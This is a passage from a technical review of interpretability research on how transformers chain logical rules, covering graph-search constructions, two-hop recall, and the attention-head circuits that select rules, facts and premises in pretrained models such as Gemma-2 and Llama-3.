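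The k-hop task suits doubling because every hop leads to an earlier position. Most language models have a causal mask, which stops a position from reading later ones. In a shuffled list of rules, the edge 5→9 may come before 2→5, and the position of 9 then cannot read from the 5 in 2→5. Brinkmann and colleagues' network avoids some of this problem because the registers in its examples are near the end of the list, where they can read most of the edges.

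Removing the mask lets doubling happen everywhere. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers without a mask to find the next step toward a goal in a directed graph without cycles. This task is also a proof search in which each rule has a single condition. Given the fact that Alice is a mammal and a list of rules such as "if Alice is warm-blooded, then Alice can shiver", the model must name the next step in proving that she can shiver. Several rules can lead to the same conclusion, unlike in a tree.

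Their analysis suggests that the model searches from all nodes at once. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, or the set of nodes that can reach it, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is reachable from node 1 and node 5 is reachable from node 3, the next layer can record that node 5 is reachable from node 1.

To test this, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights to identify those that affected the answer or other important weights. They then changed parts of the input to see what each weight depended on. In nearly all examples, they found an unbroken series of merges covering the path to the goal, while an untrained model showed no such series. But the test discards attention that does not fit the proposed algorithm, so the model may use other methods alongside it. The merges also often failed to double the size of the sets. A model trained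 on searches of up to 12 steps could handle searches of 13 and 14 steps but no longer ones.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) combines doubling with written steps. Its transformers write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch and backtracks when it fails. Before each move, a network with k ≥ 3 layers can check, without writing anything, whether a branch reaches the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, counting the move itself. These proofs, too, are for transformers without a causal mask, and Ma and Sojoudi checked them by computer. The table compares this method with climbing and with the k-hop results.

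| Layers | One level per layer | Hops learned by Sanford and colleagues' models | Steps visible in Ma and Sojoudi's construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 9 |

The columns describe different tasks, and the last one gives what a network can do with suitable weights rather than what training produces. Checking more steps ahead also doesn't guarantee a shorter search, because the check shows only that the goal can be reached within that many steps, not which branch reaches it fastest.

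Models can learn different algorithms for the same task. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between learned representations of edges, rather than by tracing the path layer by layer.

### What training has to supply

A network that could chain rules silently may still fail to learn how. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies this problem using a task that applies k functions in a row, each to the output of the one before. It proves that if the training data gives only the final answers, a broad class of learning methods using realistic amounts of computation needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. With a curriculum, gradient-based training can teach the task to a transformer whose depth is proportional to log k, and the number of examples grows only polynomially.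 The curriculum follows the doubling construction, starting with one hop and moving to two, four and so on, so that each stage trains the next layer.

Maltoni and Ferrara saw something similar without designing a curriculum. Learning to write the full path gives the network easy problems along with hard ones, because the last nodes are close to the goal and some paths are short. After one epoch, the network predicted nodes near the goal much more accurately than distant ones and solved only some examples of one or a few hops. By the tenth epoch, it handled long paths reliably. A yes-or-no answer has no such easy steps, which may be why the network failed to learn the reachability version once the bias was gone.

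Saparov and colleagues found that the mix of training problems also affects performance. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly on five-step searches, even though its training data included some. A model trained on equal shares of short and long searches was nearly perfect.

Even with balanced data, the share of training runs in which an eight-layer network learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models did not reliably learn the task from fewer examples. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, but allowed that much larger models or a curriculum might do so. They trained small networks from scratch on a single task, so their result provides only weak evidence about large models that have learned from general text.

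A model that writes out its steps doesn't need many layers, but it can still be hard to train. With three layers, Saparov and colleagues' models could learn depth-first search at every graph size tried, though they still had difficulty with the larger graphs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer Brinkmann and colleagues' tree task if the model can first write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it. One head finds the next node, and the other detects when the path has reached the root and switches direction. Each edge enters as a single vector that already combines parent and child, so the model doesn't need a layer for copying.

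### Two hops in pretrained models

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked at whether six pretrained models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters answer two-step questions one step, or hop, at a time. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads to John Lennon, whom they call the bridge entity, and the second to Yoko Ono. The models had to recall both facts from training, so the questions don't test whether a model can apply rules given in the prompt. To exclude shortcuts, the researchers dropped questions that a model could still answer after "Imagine" or "the performer of" was removed.

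Researchers examined the activations with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from one prompt into a second prompt that leads the model to generate a description of what the vector represents. If the model outputs "John Lennon", the vector contained enough information to identify him.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of "Imagine", at layer 8.9 on average. The answer appeared at the last token of the question, at layer 13.5 on average. These averages cover only correctly answered questions for which Patchscopes could recover the entity, 46% for the bridge and 74% for the answer. When the model could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them, the bridge appeared later, at layer 11.9.

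The delay may explain the failures. If the first hop finishes late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model another pass through the layers in between. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. They counted a success if any pair of layers worked, so the figures show how much the method could repair if one knew which layers to use. The explanation applies only partly to rules in the prompt, because later layers can still read those from their original positions if they have heads that can do the lookup.

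The order of the hops is less clear at the last token. In three of the six models, the bridge entity appeared there later on average than the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the average was layer 14.3 for the bridge entity and 13.5 for the answer. If the hops strictly followed one another at that token, the bridge entity should appear first. However, the two averages cover different sets of questions, so this result doesn't rule out sequential hops.

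Later papers disagree on whether models resolve the hops in order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that reasoning progresses from layer to layer, and proposes running the same layers repeatedly to make two-hop answers more reliable. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) extends the Patchscopes test to questions with up to four hops and often finds the reverse order. For three-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the answer was recoverable at the last token from layer 4.6 on average, while the two bridge entities appeared only at layers 17.8 and 15.3. Such an early answer may come from a shortcut, or from a process that doesn't take one hop at a time. Patchscopes can't distinguish these, because it shows what information a vector contains but not how the model obtained it.

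Silent two-hop reasoning may also be rare in models of this size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a birth-year question that required identifying an intermediate person. They were almost perfect on the one-hop version, but most stayed close to random guessing on the two-hop version. Only the transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%.

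## How pretrained models find the rule and facts a question needs

The two-hop questions about songs and spouses made models recall facts from training. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues instead put every fact and rule in the prompt and traced how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B find the ones a question needs. Each problem has two rules, three facts and one question:

- Rules: A or B implies C. D implies E.
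- Facts: A true, B false, D true.
- Question: the truth value of C.

The model must answer with a short proof that begins with the fact it relies on. Here it should write that A is true, quote the first rule, and conclude that C is true. If the question is about E, the proof should begin with D. One rule always has two conditions, joined by "or" or "and", and the other always has one. When a rule's conditions fail, the correct verdict is "undetermined", because the rule then doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. The letters and truth values change from problem to problem, and a few solved examples at the start of the prompt show the model the format.

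Gemma-2-27B wrote 86% of its proofs correctly on the full problem. The two smaller models did worse with "and", so Hong and colleagues studied them only on the "or" version, where Gemma-2-9B reached about 83%. Mistral-7B reached about 70% on questions about the two-condition rule and 96% on questions about the other rule, so its main difficulty was choosing between A and B.

The analysis concerns the first token of the proof, A in the example, because it requires the most reasoning that the model doesn't write out. The model must find the rule that concludes C, look up the facts that the rule depends on, and choose A over B because A is true. Whenever the models got an "or" question wrong, the first token of their proof was the wrong letter.

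Each of these questions takes only one rule application to answer, so the model never has to use a derived conclusion as a premise. The task therefore tests selection much more than chaining. When the model writes the first token, it has not yet stated any conclusion. Its search amounts to a single step of backward chaining.

Even the selection is fairly easy. There is only one distractor rule, and C appears just once in the problem before the question, so the model can find the right rule by matching a letter. Matching a letter would not be enough if two rules concluded C. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems as simplified and one-hop. Hong and colleagues themselves list longer chains as future work.

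### Four families of heads

To find the heads involved, Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E and left the rest of the prompt alone, which changes the correct first token from A to D. They then ran the original prompt, replaced one head's output with its output on the changed prompt, and measured how far the logit difference between A and D moved. On this scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model favours D as strongly as it would on the changed prompt, so a high score means that the head strongly affects the answer. Most experiments averaged over 60 pairs of prompts.

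Only a few heads stood out. The MLPs mostly scored below 0.1, apart from the first-layer MLP, which earlier researchers treated as an extension of the token embedding. The researchers then repeated the test on each head's query, key and value separately and looked at where the heads attend. They sorted 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B into four families. The notation (19,11) means head 11 in layer 19.

| Family | Heads | Position where they act | Main target of attention | What matters when the question changes |
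|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | (19,11), (21,7), (22,5), (23,12) | the queried variable in the question | the conclusion of the queried rule: over 85% for (19,11) | query |
| Rule-moving | (20,7), (23,6), (24,15) | the colon before the answer | the queried variable in the question: about 50% for (23,6) | value |
| Fact-processing | (24,5), (25,7), (26,0), (26,12) | the colon | the relevant fact: about 60% for (26,12) | query |
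| Decision | (28,12), (30,9) | the colon | the letter to write: about 80% for (30,9) | query |

The percentages are average shares of a head's attention to the current problem, excluding its attention to the solved examples.

The process starts at the C in the question, where head (19,11)'s query depends on the queried variable. The head attends to the C at the end of "A or B implies C". That C comes after the rule's conditions, so its vector can already contain information about A and B, which the head copies to the question. In Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model, this information gets there when the model copies each rule's first letter to its conclusion. Hong and colleagues did not examine how it gets there in the pretrained models.

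Changing the question doesn't change the keys at the rules, so the researchers used a different prompt to test them. They swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and put the keys from the swapped prompt into the original run. This should make a head that searches for the rule ending in C attend to the wrong place and retrieve the wrong content. The patch did the most damage at the keys used by (19,11), (22,5), (23,12) and (17,9). However, (17,9) is not one of the 13 heads, and (21,7) is one of them but did not stand out. Heads in Gemma-2-9B share keys in pairs, so the test can't distinguish the effects of the two heads in a pair.

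Information about the rule is now at the question, but the model writes its answer from a later position, the colon after "Answer". Head (23,6) moves the information to that colon. Patching the head's value has a large effect, while patching its query or key does not, so it attends to the position of the queried variable with or without those patches.

The rule-locating and rule-moving heads sit in overlapping layers, and a head can use only what earlier layers have produced. The rule-moving head in layer 20 can pass on only the result from head (19,11), because the other rule-locating heads come later. The rule-moving heads in layers 23 and 24 can also pass on results from heads in layers 21 and 22.

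Next, the fact-processing heads look up the facts. At the colon, head (26,12) attends mostly to the statement that A is true. To test whether these heads respond to truth values, Hong and colleagues kept the question about C but made A false and B true, so that the correct first token became B. They then patched the keys in the list of facts. In Mistral-7B, only one set of keys had a strong effect, with a score of about 0.34, and the two main fact-processing heads use that set.

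In Gemma-2-9B, the important keys included those of (26,12) and (25,7), but also those of heads outside the 13. One of these heads, (23,13), usually finds the right fact when the question is about the one-condition rule but is unreliable for the "or" rule. The researchers think this is why the head didn't show up when they changed the question.

The decision heads come last. When the model answers correctly, (30,9) concentrates on the letter that the model is about to write. A head could do this by checking the truth values itself or by relying on what earlier heads have found. The flipped facts help to tell these apart in Mistral-7B. Patching the decision heads' keys in the list of facts had little effect, but patching the query of one decision head at the colon scored about 0.28. The truth values therefore reach the decision head through its query, which depends on earlier heads' output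 at the colon. (Hong and colleagues reserve the name "decision head" for this last family, although the rule-moving and fact-processing heads also act where the model is about to write its choice.)

Mistral-7B has the same four families, and some of its heads are more sharply focused. Its main rule-locating head, (12,9), puts 93% of its attention on the conclusion of the queried rule. The families overlap somewhat. Head (14,26) belongs to two of them because it helps locate the rule at the question and process facts at the colon. Another head moves rule information only when the question is about the one-condition rule. Two more rule-locating heads, (9,25) and (9,26), scored only slightly above zero when patched alone, probably because the other heads in their group compensated for the patched one. Their importance became clear only when the researchers patched all four heads that share the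 same keys together.

### Testing the 13 heads together

The scores so far show that changing a head changes the answer. To test whether the 13 heads are enough, Hong and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on the original prompt but fixed every other head, from the question onward, at its output on the changed prompt. The MLPs ran normally. If the 13 heads are enough, the model should still favor A, even though the other heads' outputs come from a prompt that asks about E.

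The table gives the resulting logit difference as a fraction of the intact model's. A score of 1 means the right letter's logit is higher by the same amount as in the intact model, and a score of −1 means the wrong letter's logit is higher by that amount.

| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the empty circuit) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
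| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

94% is a striking result for 13 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 attention heads. Without the rule-locating or decision heads, the circuit does no better than the empty circuit.

Without the fact-processing heads, the circuit keeps 60% of its effect in Gemma-2-9B and 38% in Mistral-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, the full circuit raises the score from −1.0 to 0.94, a gain of 1.94, while the circuit without these heads raises it to 0.17, a gain of 1.17. Hong and colleagues conclude that all four families of heads are critical because removing any one leaves almost no effect, but these results don't support that claim for the fact-processing heads.

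The choice of metric may explain this. The test compares the logits of A and D. A model can give A the higher logit just by identifying that the question concerns the rule containing A and B, without using the truth values. It could therefore score well even if it confused A with B. The flipped facts are better evidence for the fact-processing heads than this test is.

The test also leaves intact whatever the model does while it reads the rules and facts, such as recording that A and B belong to the same rule. This holds for every row of the table, including the first. The 94% therefore measures how well 13 heads account for the part of the computation that depends on the question. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They define a reasoning circuit narrowly, as components that respond to the question and affect the answer, and do not explain the preparatory work in lower layers.

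### Waiting for the question

Hong and colleagues call the models' reasoning lazy, after lazy evaluation in programming, which computes a result only when it is needed. The circuit in Gemma-2-9B becomes active mainly after the model has read the question, and it retrieves only what the question requires. A model that reasoned eagerly, by forward chaining, would instead look back at the rules on reading that A is true, derive that C is true, and store the result in case the question required it.

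The main experiment's result was almost guaranteed, because changing the question cannot reveal any work the model does before reading it. Flipping the facts is a somewhat better test, because a model that works before reading the question would process the truth values where they appear. In Mistral-7B, patching the queries and values at the positions of the facts had little effect on the first token of the answer. But this test is limited too, because that token names a premise. A stored verdict on C would do little to help the model choose it, even if it helped the model write the verdict at the end.

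A pretrained model's strategy can depend on the order of the prompt. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a simpler selection task, in which Llama-70B had to find an item in a list, such as the fruit. When the question came after the list, a small set of middle-layer heads, acting at the end of the prompt, searched the list using queries that encoded what to look for. The researchers transferred these queries to a prompt with a different list and question. In 86% of cases, the model then chose the item that fitted the transferred query.

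When the question came before the list, the same transfer almost never worked. The model could check each item as it read it, and it seemed to mark the ones that matched. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced an item's activations with those from a prompt in which that item was the right answer, and made sure that no other item was marked. The model then chose the marked item regardless of the actual question. The same replacement had little effect when the question came last. The searching heads stayed partly active when the question came first, so the model can use both methods at once.

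In Hong and colleagues' prompts, the question always comes last, but the model could still combine facts and rules before reading it. One version of Chen and colleagues' task, which uses a different prompt order, gives some evidence that pretrained models do this. The prompt gives the facts first, then a logical expression that defines C in terms of A and B, and finally a request for the value of C. The researchers flipped one fact and restored the original activations at individual positions. In the middle layers, restoring them at the expression's last token had the largest effect. That token comes before the request, so the model had begun to combine the facts with the expression before reading the request.

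Such early computation is easier in Chen and colleagues' task than in Hong and colleagues' for two reasons. Hong and colleagues' prompts put the rules before the facts, so no truth value can reach the position of a rule. Their prompts also have two rules to choose from, whereas Chen and colleagues' one-hop problems have only one expression, which must be the relevant one.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) also describes early inference, in which a model stores inferences in its activations while it processes the prompt, and a small set of late heads reads the stored result when the model produces its decision. Patching 12 such heads recovered 72% of the decision in Gemma-2-9B and 82% in Mistral-7B, while patching random heads recovered almost nothing. The experiments used only 12 problem instances and a different task, but they included the two models that Hong and colleagues describe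 as lazy, so laziness is probably not a fixed property of either.

### The next step of the proof and the larger model

After writing that A is true, the model has to quote the rule it is using. Hong and colleagues repeated the patching at this point and found that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B use their rule-locating and decision heads again. In Gemma-2-9B, the rule-locating heads now matter at two positions, the queried variable in the question and the letter the model has just written, which both hold information about the rule. The decision heads act just before the rule begins.

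The reuse makes it more plausible that the heads perform general operations, such as finding a rule or picking a letter, rather than operations tied to the first token of a proof. It also fits with *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which points out that simple components such as induction heads contribute to many different tasks. But the proof in this problem uses only one rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the same heads would find a second rule for a second hop.

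Gemma-2-27B has heads of all four kinds, as well as some that respond to whether the rule contains "and" or "or". It also appears to do more in parallel than Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-9B, the fact-processing heads affect the answer mostly through the decision heads, while in Gemma-2-27B several fact-processing heads also raise or lower the logits directly.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's extra components contribute to its higher accuracy. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the 27B model was tested on both "and" and "or", while the 9B model was tested only on "or". Some of the extra components may be there because the larger model's task was harder. They also analyzed the larger model less thoroughly because they had limited computing power, and they report no sufficiency test for it.

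### A small model trained on the task

Hong and colleagues had expected something less orderly, because they had first studied small transformers trained only on problems of this kind. The one that they analyzed most closely has three layers with three attention heads each and no MLPs. It was the smallest network to solve every test problem. Its problems are longer than those for the pretrained models, with an additional hop in each chain:

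- Two-condition chain: K implies D, V implies E, and D or E implies A.
- Single-condition chain: P implies T, and T implies S.

The facts give truth values for K, V and P, and the question asks about A or S. As before, the researchers focused on the first token of the proof, which names one of the three facts.

By the end of the second layer, the vector at the question encodes which chain the question is about. If it is the single-condition chain, the third layer puts over 90% of its attention on the question. A probe can already read the right letter there with 97% accuracy, so the third layer only has to copy it. If it is the two-condition chain, the third layer puts less than 5% of its attention on the question and attends to the rules and facts instead.

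The researchers tested this signal by adding and subtracting it. When they subtracted it on questions about the single-condition chain, the network consistently wrote the correct first letter for the other chain. When they added it on questions about the two-condition chain, the third layer attended to the question, as expected, but the network failed to write the correct letter for the single-condition chain on over 90% of problems. The signal can change what the third layer attends to, but it can't supply an answer that the earlier layers haven't computed.

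For the two-condition chain, the network builds its answer in parts. After two layers, a probe at the position where the answer begins finds a letter with a suitable truth value. This is a true letter if the rule says "or", since one true condition is enough to prove the conclusion, and a false letter if it says "and", since one false condition is enough to block the proof. That letter may still belong to the wrong chain. Two heads in the third layer identify the letters that start the queried chain, and the network combines the two results. For example, if the rule says "or" and only K and P are true, the first result narrows the answer to K or P. If the queried chain starts with K and V, the combined answer is K. Hong and colleagues have not fully verified this combining step, but they showed that the third layer depends on the first result. When they replaced that result with one from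 a problem that had the other connective, accuracy fell from 100% to about 71%.

The pretrained models find the rule, then look up its facts, then choose one. Hong and colleagues describe the small network's reasoning as intermingled because it starts to sort the facts by truth value before it has identified which of them belong to the queried chain, and its last layer both matches the facts to the chain and chooses one.

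The cause of this contrast is unclear. In the pretrained models, each family uses the results of the one before it, so the full sequence needs at least four layers, and a three-layer network could not have learned it however it was trained. The two kinds of model also differ in size, in whether they have MLPs, and in the length of the problems they were given. To find out whether training on a single task leads to intermingled steps, researchers would have to train a deeper network on the same short problems the pretrained models were given.

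Hong and colleagues also say that the small network is not lazy, because it has part of the answer by the second layer. But their probes find this partial answer at the question or after it, which shows that the network starts in an early layer, not that it starts before it processes the question.

In support, they cite an earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, from 2024. In that paper, researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on synthetic school mathematics problems, which describe how quantities depend on one another and then ask for one of them. Probes applied at the end of the description, before the question, identified which quantities depended on which with about 99% accuracy, even for quantities the solution did not need. This is more direct evidence of eager processing in a model trained on one task. However, to use the probe, the researchers had to add the names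 of the two quantities to the end of the text, so the model could have worked out part of the relationship as it read those names, much as it would after reading a question.

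## How models choose premises and rules while writing out a proof

The proofs in *A Implies B* use only one rule, so the models make their main choice once, before the first token. A longer proof needs a new premise and a new rule at every hop, and one poor choice can spoil the rest. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) gives an example from ProntoQA, a set of deduction problems about invented creatures. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had to decide whether Alex is hot. It established in four correct hops that Alex is a dumpus. The rules "Every dumpus is not hot" and "Dumpuses are vumpuses" then both matched. The model wrote the rule about vumpuses, which was valid but led away from the question, and it soon ended with "Numpuses are jompuses", a rule that the prompt doesn't contain. It had applied every rule correctly until that last sentence, but had selected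 the wrong rule to follow.

### Ten predictions in Llama-2

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, made an early attempt to trace such choices inside a pretrained model. They gave Llama-2 7B six solved examples and then a ProntoQA problem, such as whether Max is bright given that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, and Max is a lempus. A correct answer has five sentences. The first two repeat the fact about Max and the rule about lempuses, and the third states what follows from them, that Max is a tumpus. The fourth repeats the rule about tumpuses, and the fifth states the conclusion that Max is bright.

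Dutta and colleagues treated each sentence as two predictions. The first word is a decision because it determines which fact or rule comes next. The last word is either copied from the prompt, as in "Max is a lempus", or inferred, as in "Max is a tumpus".

The heads the researchers had picked out for inference could handle all ten predictions. When they knocked out between 475 and 663 of the model's 1,024 heads, depending on the prediction, the model kept 88% to 100% of its accuracy. The researchers had expected to find separate circuits for decisions, copies and inferences, but many of the same heads mattered for all three kinds of prediction.

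Some of this overlap may come from the method. To score a head on decisions, the researchers knocked out every head at the last token and then restored only that one. A head could score well by helping the model write any sensible word at that point, regardless of which creature is correct. The researchers also chose the copying heads differently, by how much each head attended to the word the model should copy, so the groups are not strictly comparable.

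Dutta and colleagues then worked backward from the heads that write the answer, following each head's strongest attention link. All the answer-writing heads came after layer 16, halfway through the network. Several wrote the same answer in parallel, using information from different places. In one problem, the model had written that Stella is an impus and that an impus is a jompus, and next had to conclude that Stella is a jompus. Four heads took "jompus" from the original problem, and four took it from the sentence the model had just written. The model thus seems to use its own written steps without depending on them alone. Attention links aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't show what would happen if one of the routes were missing.

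The first half of the network seems to connect related names. A probe given the vectors of two names could detect whether the prompt linked them, and it did best between layers 10 and 15. A linear probe failed at this, so the researchers used a four-layer network as the probe, which may have computed part of the relation itself.

Llama-2 7B also reasoned poorly, getting every step and the verdict right on only 35.9% of problems about invented creatures. Later researchers studied better models and used a format that made the choices of premises and rules easier to isolate.

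### Three uncertain tokens in each step

Nguyen and colleagues used the notation shown near the start of this report, which they had introduced in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) to improve models' reasoning. On five-hop problems from ProofWriter, a benchmark of facts and rules in English, Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.8% with ordinary written reasoning and 68.7% with the notation. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 57.8% to 78.7%. The notation's running list of known facts was important because it helped the models avoid loops.

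Here is one step from a problem with four facts and 13 rules:

```
KB = {O, M, J, F}
=> F(KB['O'], Rule2) => 'U'
```

Rule 2 is "If O then U". Most of the second line is easy to predict. The format determines the arrows and the letter F, and the models are usually confident about the conclusion, U, because the rule number before it identifies the rule it comes from. They are least confident about the premise O, the closing bracket that ends premise selection, and the number 2.

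The model's uncertainty about the premise may come from having two valid options rather than from the difficulty of the problem. The question asks about N, and rule 5 is "If M then N", so M was as valid a premise as O and would have answered the question in one hop. The proof derives U first instead. Even a perfect reasoner would have to split its probability between O and M unless the solved examples showed which to prefer.

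The model has less freedom when it writes the bracket and the rule number, but it has to search the rules. To close the bracket after O, it has to know that some rule requires only O. To write the rule number, 2, it has to find that rule among the 13.

Models also make mistakes in these choices. In the team's 2025 paper, the errors included applying a rule without all its conditions and continuing to derive facts with no clear stopping point. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) reports that many of the remaining errors came from selecting the wrong rule, or from a mismatch between the question and the known facts at the final answer.

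### Five ways to change a proof

To find the heads behind each choice, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. They kept only pairs with the same structure, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. They made five kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| A known fact | one letter in the KB list becomes another | a different premise |
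| The conditions of the rules | E follows from B alone, or only from B and R | stop after B, or add a premise |
| The content of the rules | "If L then N" moves from rule 3 to rule 2 | rule 2 instead of rule 3 |
| The premise already written | I becomes V | rule 8 instead of rule 4 |
| The order of search in the solved examples | newest fact first, or listed facts first | a different premise |

The second row is the least obvious, so it is worth working through. The known facts are M, R and L, and the proof has already derived B and T. These are the rules that differ:

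| | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 5 | If P, R then V | If B, R then E |
| Rule 7 | If B then E | If O then E |
| Next token after B | closing bracket | comma |

In both prompts, the model has just written B as a premise. In the clean prompt, rule 7 needs only B, so the model should close the bracket. In the corrupted prompt, no rule gives E from B alone, but rule 5 gives E from B and R, so the model should write a comma and then R.

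The researchers then restored the clean output of one head at a time in the corrupted run and measured the logit difference between the bracket and the comma. Patching at rules 5 and 7 identifies the reading heads, and patching just after B identifies the decision heads. Five kinds of change and two places to patch give ten groups of heads.

A head writes its output at the position where it acts, even if the information came from elsewhere. A reading head in this study therefore processes a fact or rule at the position where that fact or rule appears. To bring that information to the position where the model makes its choice, the model needs a head that acts there or somewhere in between. A head labeled a "decision head" may do this, make the choice, or both. In the circuit for silent reasoning described in the previous section, by contrast, the rule-locating heads act at the question and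 the fact-processing heads act at the colon before the answer.

The change to the facts has another limitation. In their example, Nguyen and colleagues replace the fact that the proof uses next. A head could get a high score by carrying the new letter from its place in the list to the point of choice, without helping to select that place. The comparison can show how the chosen premise reaches the output, but it is weaker evidence of why the model chose that premise over the other facts.

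### A few heads account for most of each choice

Nguyen and colleagues tested five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), and three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8 and 30 billion). In each model, about 3% of the heads, acting just before the choice, accounted for most of that choice. Restoring these heads together recovered nearly all of the logit difference for premise selection and rule selection, and roughly 60% to 85% for stopping. Corrupting the same heads in a clean run removed most of the logit difference.

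The 3% is far smaller than the share of heads that Dutta and colleagues had to keep, which was between a third and a little over half, but the two experiments measured different things. Dutta and colleagues knocked out all the other heads, so the remaining heads had to do everything needed to write the right word. Nguyen and colleagues left the other heads running on the corrupted prompt, where they could still supply everything the two prompts have in common, such as the format of the proof. The 3% are therefore the heads that carry the information distinguishing one choice from another.

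Rule selection depends most on individual heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single head restored more than 30% of the logit difference, and the best heads in the Qwen models restored more than 12%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a few heads are enough because the model has already written the premise when it chooses the rule, so there is little left to decide.

A single head could plausibly handle much of the rule selection. If the premise is L and rule 3 is "If L then N", a head acting just before the rule number could match L against the rules' conditions and retrieve the number 3. Because the number comes before the condition in the prompt, an earlier head would first have to copy it forward to the position of L. This would resemble the deduction heads in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing network, which also retrieve something that came before the matching token. It would also explain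 why rule selection needs heads that act at the rule itself as well as at the point of choice. The patching scores are consistent with this mechanism but don't establish it, because they measure how much a head matters, not what it matches.

The mechanism for stopping premise selection is harder to identify. The model has to determine whether the premises so far satisfy all the conditions of a rule, which may require combining several matches. The unexplained 15% to 40% could come from MLPs, which the scores don't cover, or from many heads that each contribute a little.

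### Reading starts earlier and involves more heads

In all the models, the reading heads are in earlier layers than the decision heads, and the work of reading is spread more evenly among them. In Llama-3.1-8B, several of the main reading heads are in layers 10 to 12, while the main decision heads are in layers 17 to 30, approximately. Dutta and colleagues found a similar division in Llama-2 7B, where the heads that write the answer were all after layer 16.

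Many heads have more than one function. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads (10,1), (10,2) and (11,12), written as (layer, head), help read facts, rule conditions and rule content. Head (17,24) takes part in several decisions. Llama-3.1-8B shares heads mainly for reading, while the Qwen models share them mainly for decisions. This supports part of what Dutta and colleagues found, that the steps share components. But by using prompts that differ in only one respect, Nguyen and colleagues also found heads that matter much more for one choice than for another.

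Path patching tests which attention heads influence others. For the decision to stop, for example, changing heads (11,12) and (12,3) affected head (19,12). Information should flow in this direction, since the earlier heads act at the rule conditions and the later one acts where the model makes its choice. Head (19,12) may not read directly from the other two, however, because these path scores include indirect effects.

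The team's other 2026 paper gives a different kind of evidence that models need to connect a rule's number with its content. Nguyen and colleagues altered the attention scores of selected heads while the model read the prompt, so that each rule number attended more to the text of its own rule and less to that of other rules. On ProofWriter, this raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 79.7% to 82.5%, while Phi-4's stayed at 76.3%. The gain suggests that a weak link between number and content causes some errors, but evidently it isn't the main obstacle for Phi-4.

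### The order of the search

The fifth kind of change is to the strategy of the whole proof. Depth-first search follows up each new conclusion before returning to the other facts, while breadth-first search goes through the existing facts before turning to the new conclusion. Both are forms of forward chaining and give valid steps. The solved examples show the model which to use.

In one pair of prompts, the question is the same but the solved examples use different orders. The known facts are J, M, R, I, A and B, and the model has just derived O from R:

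```
KB = {J, M, R, I, A, B, O}
```

Rule 11 is "If O then V" and rule 10 is "If I then C", so either O or I is a valid next premise. The model should choose O, the newest fact, after depth-first examples, and I, the next fact in the list that satisfies a rule, after breadth-first examples. Because V is the queried variable, the depth-first order also gives the shorter proof here.

Nguyen and colleagues found heads that respond to this difference, but these heads had weaker effects than the other decision heads, and the effects were less consistent across models and prompt formats. Nguyen and colleagues treat these heads as a sign of the model's overall search strategy.

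A model could follow either order without representing a search, simply by copying a pattern of taking the last letter or the letter after the previous premise. In this example, O is the last letter in the list, and I comes right after R, the premise the model has just used. The same pattern holds in the solved examples shown for this pair. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by shuffling the list of known facts after each step, so that position no longer indicates which fact is newest.

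### Condition matching and stopping

Nguyen and colleagues also arrange the decisions by layer. In their account, the heads that match rule conditions come first, then those that respond to the order of search, then those that select the premise and the rule, and finally those that end premise selection.

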